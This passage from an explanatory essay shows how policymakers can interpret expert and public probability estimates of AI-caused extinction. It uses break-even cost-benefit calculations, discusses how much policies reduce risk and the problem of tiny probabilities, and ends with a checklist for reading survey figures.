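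Lohn acknowledges that different pooling rules can produce strange and varied results. For experts who have read the same articles, he recommends something closer to an average. If we treat the two experts as only 30% reliable and pool their answers this way, Belief is 5.2% and Plausibility is 75.2%. A headline saying that experts find an AI catastrophe "75% plausible" would mislead people more than the 5% has, because most of that 75% reflects our doubt about the experts.

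The formulas aren't ready to produce a number for policy, but Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on them. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. AI Impacts could easily add both questions to its next questionnaire. Lohn expects that admitting to so much ignorance may lead to more aggressive policy. That ignorance is at least as good a reason to pay for research, because a high Plausibility that comes from ignorance can fall quickly once people learn more.

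### A break-even calculation

An uncertain probability is good enough if every believable value leads to the same decision. Suppose a safety measure costs C and removes a fraction f of a risk that would cause a loss L. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × f × L, so it is worth its cost when

p > C / (f × L)

If the US government counts only the lives of 330 million Americans and values each at $10 million, extinction would be a loss of $3,300 trillion. A measure that removes 1% of the risk is then worth p × $33 trillion, where p is the probability of extinction. A $10 billion measure is worth its cost if p is at least about 0.03%, and a $1 trillion measure if p is at least about 3%. The table also shows the probabilities required for less and more effective measures.

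| Cost of the measure | Removes 0.1% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| $1 trillion | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |

If the $10 billion measure removes 1% of the risk, its benefits easily exceed its cost at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the survey's 5%, so a government considering it doesn't need to know which estimate is right. The cost would be a concern only if the true risk were closer to the public's answers in the "1 in X" format. At 1 in 30 million, removing 1% of the risk is worth about $1.1 million.

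Whether the $1 trillion measure is worth buying depends on which estimate is right. It passes at 5% and fails at 0.38%, and the tournament experts' 3% is just short of the 3.03% it needs. This makes it worth paying to find out more. Suppose a government thinks 0.4% and 5% are equally likely to be right. The average is 2.7%, so it shouldn't buy the measure yet. If research could show which figure was right, the government would buy the measure only if it was 5%, in which case the benefit would exceed the cost by $650 billion. There is a one in two chance of that, so the research would be worth up to $325 billion. No known study could settle the question, but even one with a 1% chance of doing so would be worth about $3 billion.

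The cost has to include the benefits people give up. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this case against the superintelligence ban in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI abilities and hurt industry and financial markets. Such losses could amount to tens of trillions of dollars. But a ban might also remove much more than 1% of the risk. A $50 trillion ban that halves the risk has the same 3% threshold as a $1 trillion measure that removes 1% of it.

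### What the surveys don't say about a policy

The AI Impacts survey collects estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but not of how much any law would reduce that probability. That reduction, f, matters as much as the probability itself, because a tenfold error in f changes the threshold as much as a tenfold error in C. f can also be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would increase the risk, and if they are right about a particular measure, no probability of catastrophe can justify it. Even supporters of a halt think its value depends on other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

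Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers noticed a related problem. An astronomer can estimate the asteroid risk as if people would do nothing, then separately estimate how much a plan to deflect asteroids would help. AI has no such starting point, because there would be no risk if nobody built it. Companies also make their systems easier to control as part of making a product people want to buy. So when a researcher answers 5%, policymakers need to know how much safety work and regulation that researcher expects. If the researcher assumed strict laws, policymakers can't use the 5% to show that those laws are unnecessary.

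If Anyone Builds It makes the same criticism of single probabilities, although the site advocates the opposite policy. Its footnote contrasts people who expect a catastrophe because the world can't prevent it with people who think the world could prevent it but won't. Both groups might give a probability of 50%, but the first group's view implies that no law would help much, so f is close to zero, while the second's implies that the right law could remove most of the risk.

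To estimate how much a policy would reduce the risk of extinction, a survey should ask each researcher for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it. Someone who answers 4% with the policy and 5% without it thinks the policy removes a fifth of the risk. These answers would still be guesses. AI researchers may know little about how laws work in practice, so the survey should also include people who have enforced safety rules in other industries.

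The size of the loss is also open to dispute. Economists usually base the value of a life on what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it isn't obvious that this value can be multiplied by a whole population. Doing so gives a loss of $3,300 trillion, roughly a hundred times what the United States produces in a year. Valuing each life at $1 million would make every threshold in the table ten times higher, while counting everyone on Earth would make the thresholds about 25 times lower. The survey's general question also covers milder and much later catastrophes, so a government that puts the full 5% into the formula treats these as if they would kill everyone alive now.

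### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The method stops being useful if the loss has no upper limit. Suppose the loss also includes a million billion people who might live in the future, valued at $10 million each. A $1 trillion measure that removes 1% of the risk would then be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were only 1 in 100 million. The measure would be justified even at the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, and surveying researchers would be pointless because almost any answer above zero would lead to the same decision.

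Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything you would give up in life. The same arithmetic can also support the opposite policy. Perhaps halting AI has a one in a billion chance of causing extinction, because it delays a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. If the loss is large enough, that chance also outweighs $1 trillion, and nobody can say which of two such tiny probabilities is larger.

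A policymaker can avoid this by counting mainly people who are alive or soon will be, and by distrusting any result that depends on a probability too small for evidence to distinguish from zero. The policymaker should also have some evidence that the measure works. These safeguards don't rule out concern about AI. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the $10 billion measure passes a cost-benefit test that counts only American lives, so its supporters don't need to appeal to future generations.

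### How to read the next figure

Someone in government will soon receive another percentage for the risk of human extinction, perhaps from the overdue fourth round of the AI Impacts survey. These checks take a few minutes.

1. Read the question, including its deadline and any assumptions. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which combines the median from the general question with the cause named in the loss-of-control question. Other questions make the same field look calm. O’Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which is compatible with a 5% chance of catastrophe.

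2. Find out who answered and how they were chosen. A median of 25% from people who work on preventing extinction doesn't contradict 5% from published researchers. If the figure comes from one famous person, check whether that person has given others.

3. Ask for the spread, and compare it with the break-even point. If a measure needs a probability of 3%, the share of researchers above 3% is more useful than the median. On the long-run question, 58% gave at least 5%, so most respondents were above that threshold, but a large minority may not have been.

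4. Look at the answer format, and be suspicious of small differences. A change from 5% to 4% between surveys means little when a different format might change the answer by much more. Adding up several answers can also show whether they make sense together. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely by 2030. Anyone who finds that hard to believe should check what counted as catastrophic and how far the risks overlap.

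5. Decide what you would do differently if the number were ten times higher or lower. If the answer is nothing, you can stop arguing about the number. If the answer is "support a ban" or "oppose one", ask the experts about the ban itself, and ask voters or their representatives how much risk they would accept. Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security professionals that compares the two. Most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. They aren't AI researchers, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey. But their answers say something about what risk is acceptable, which no estimate of its size can do.
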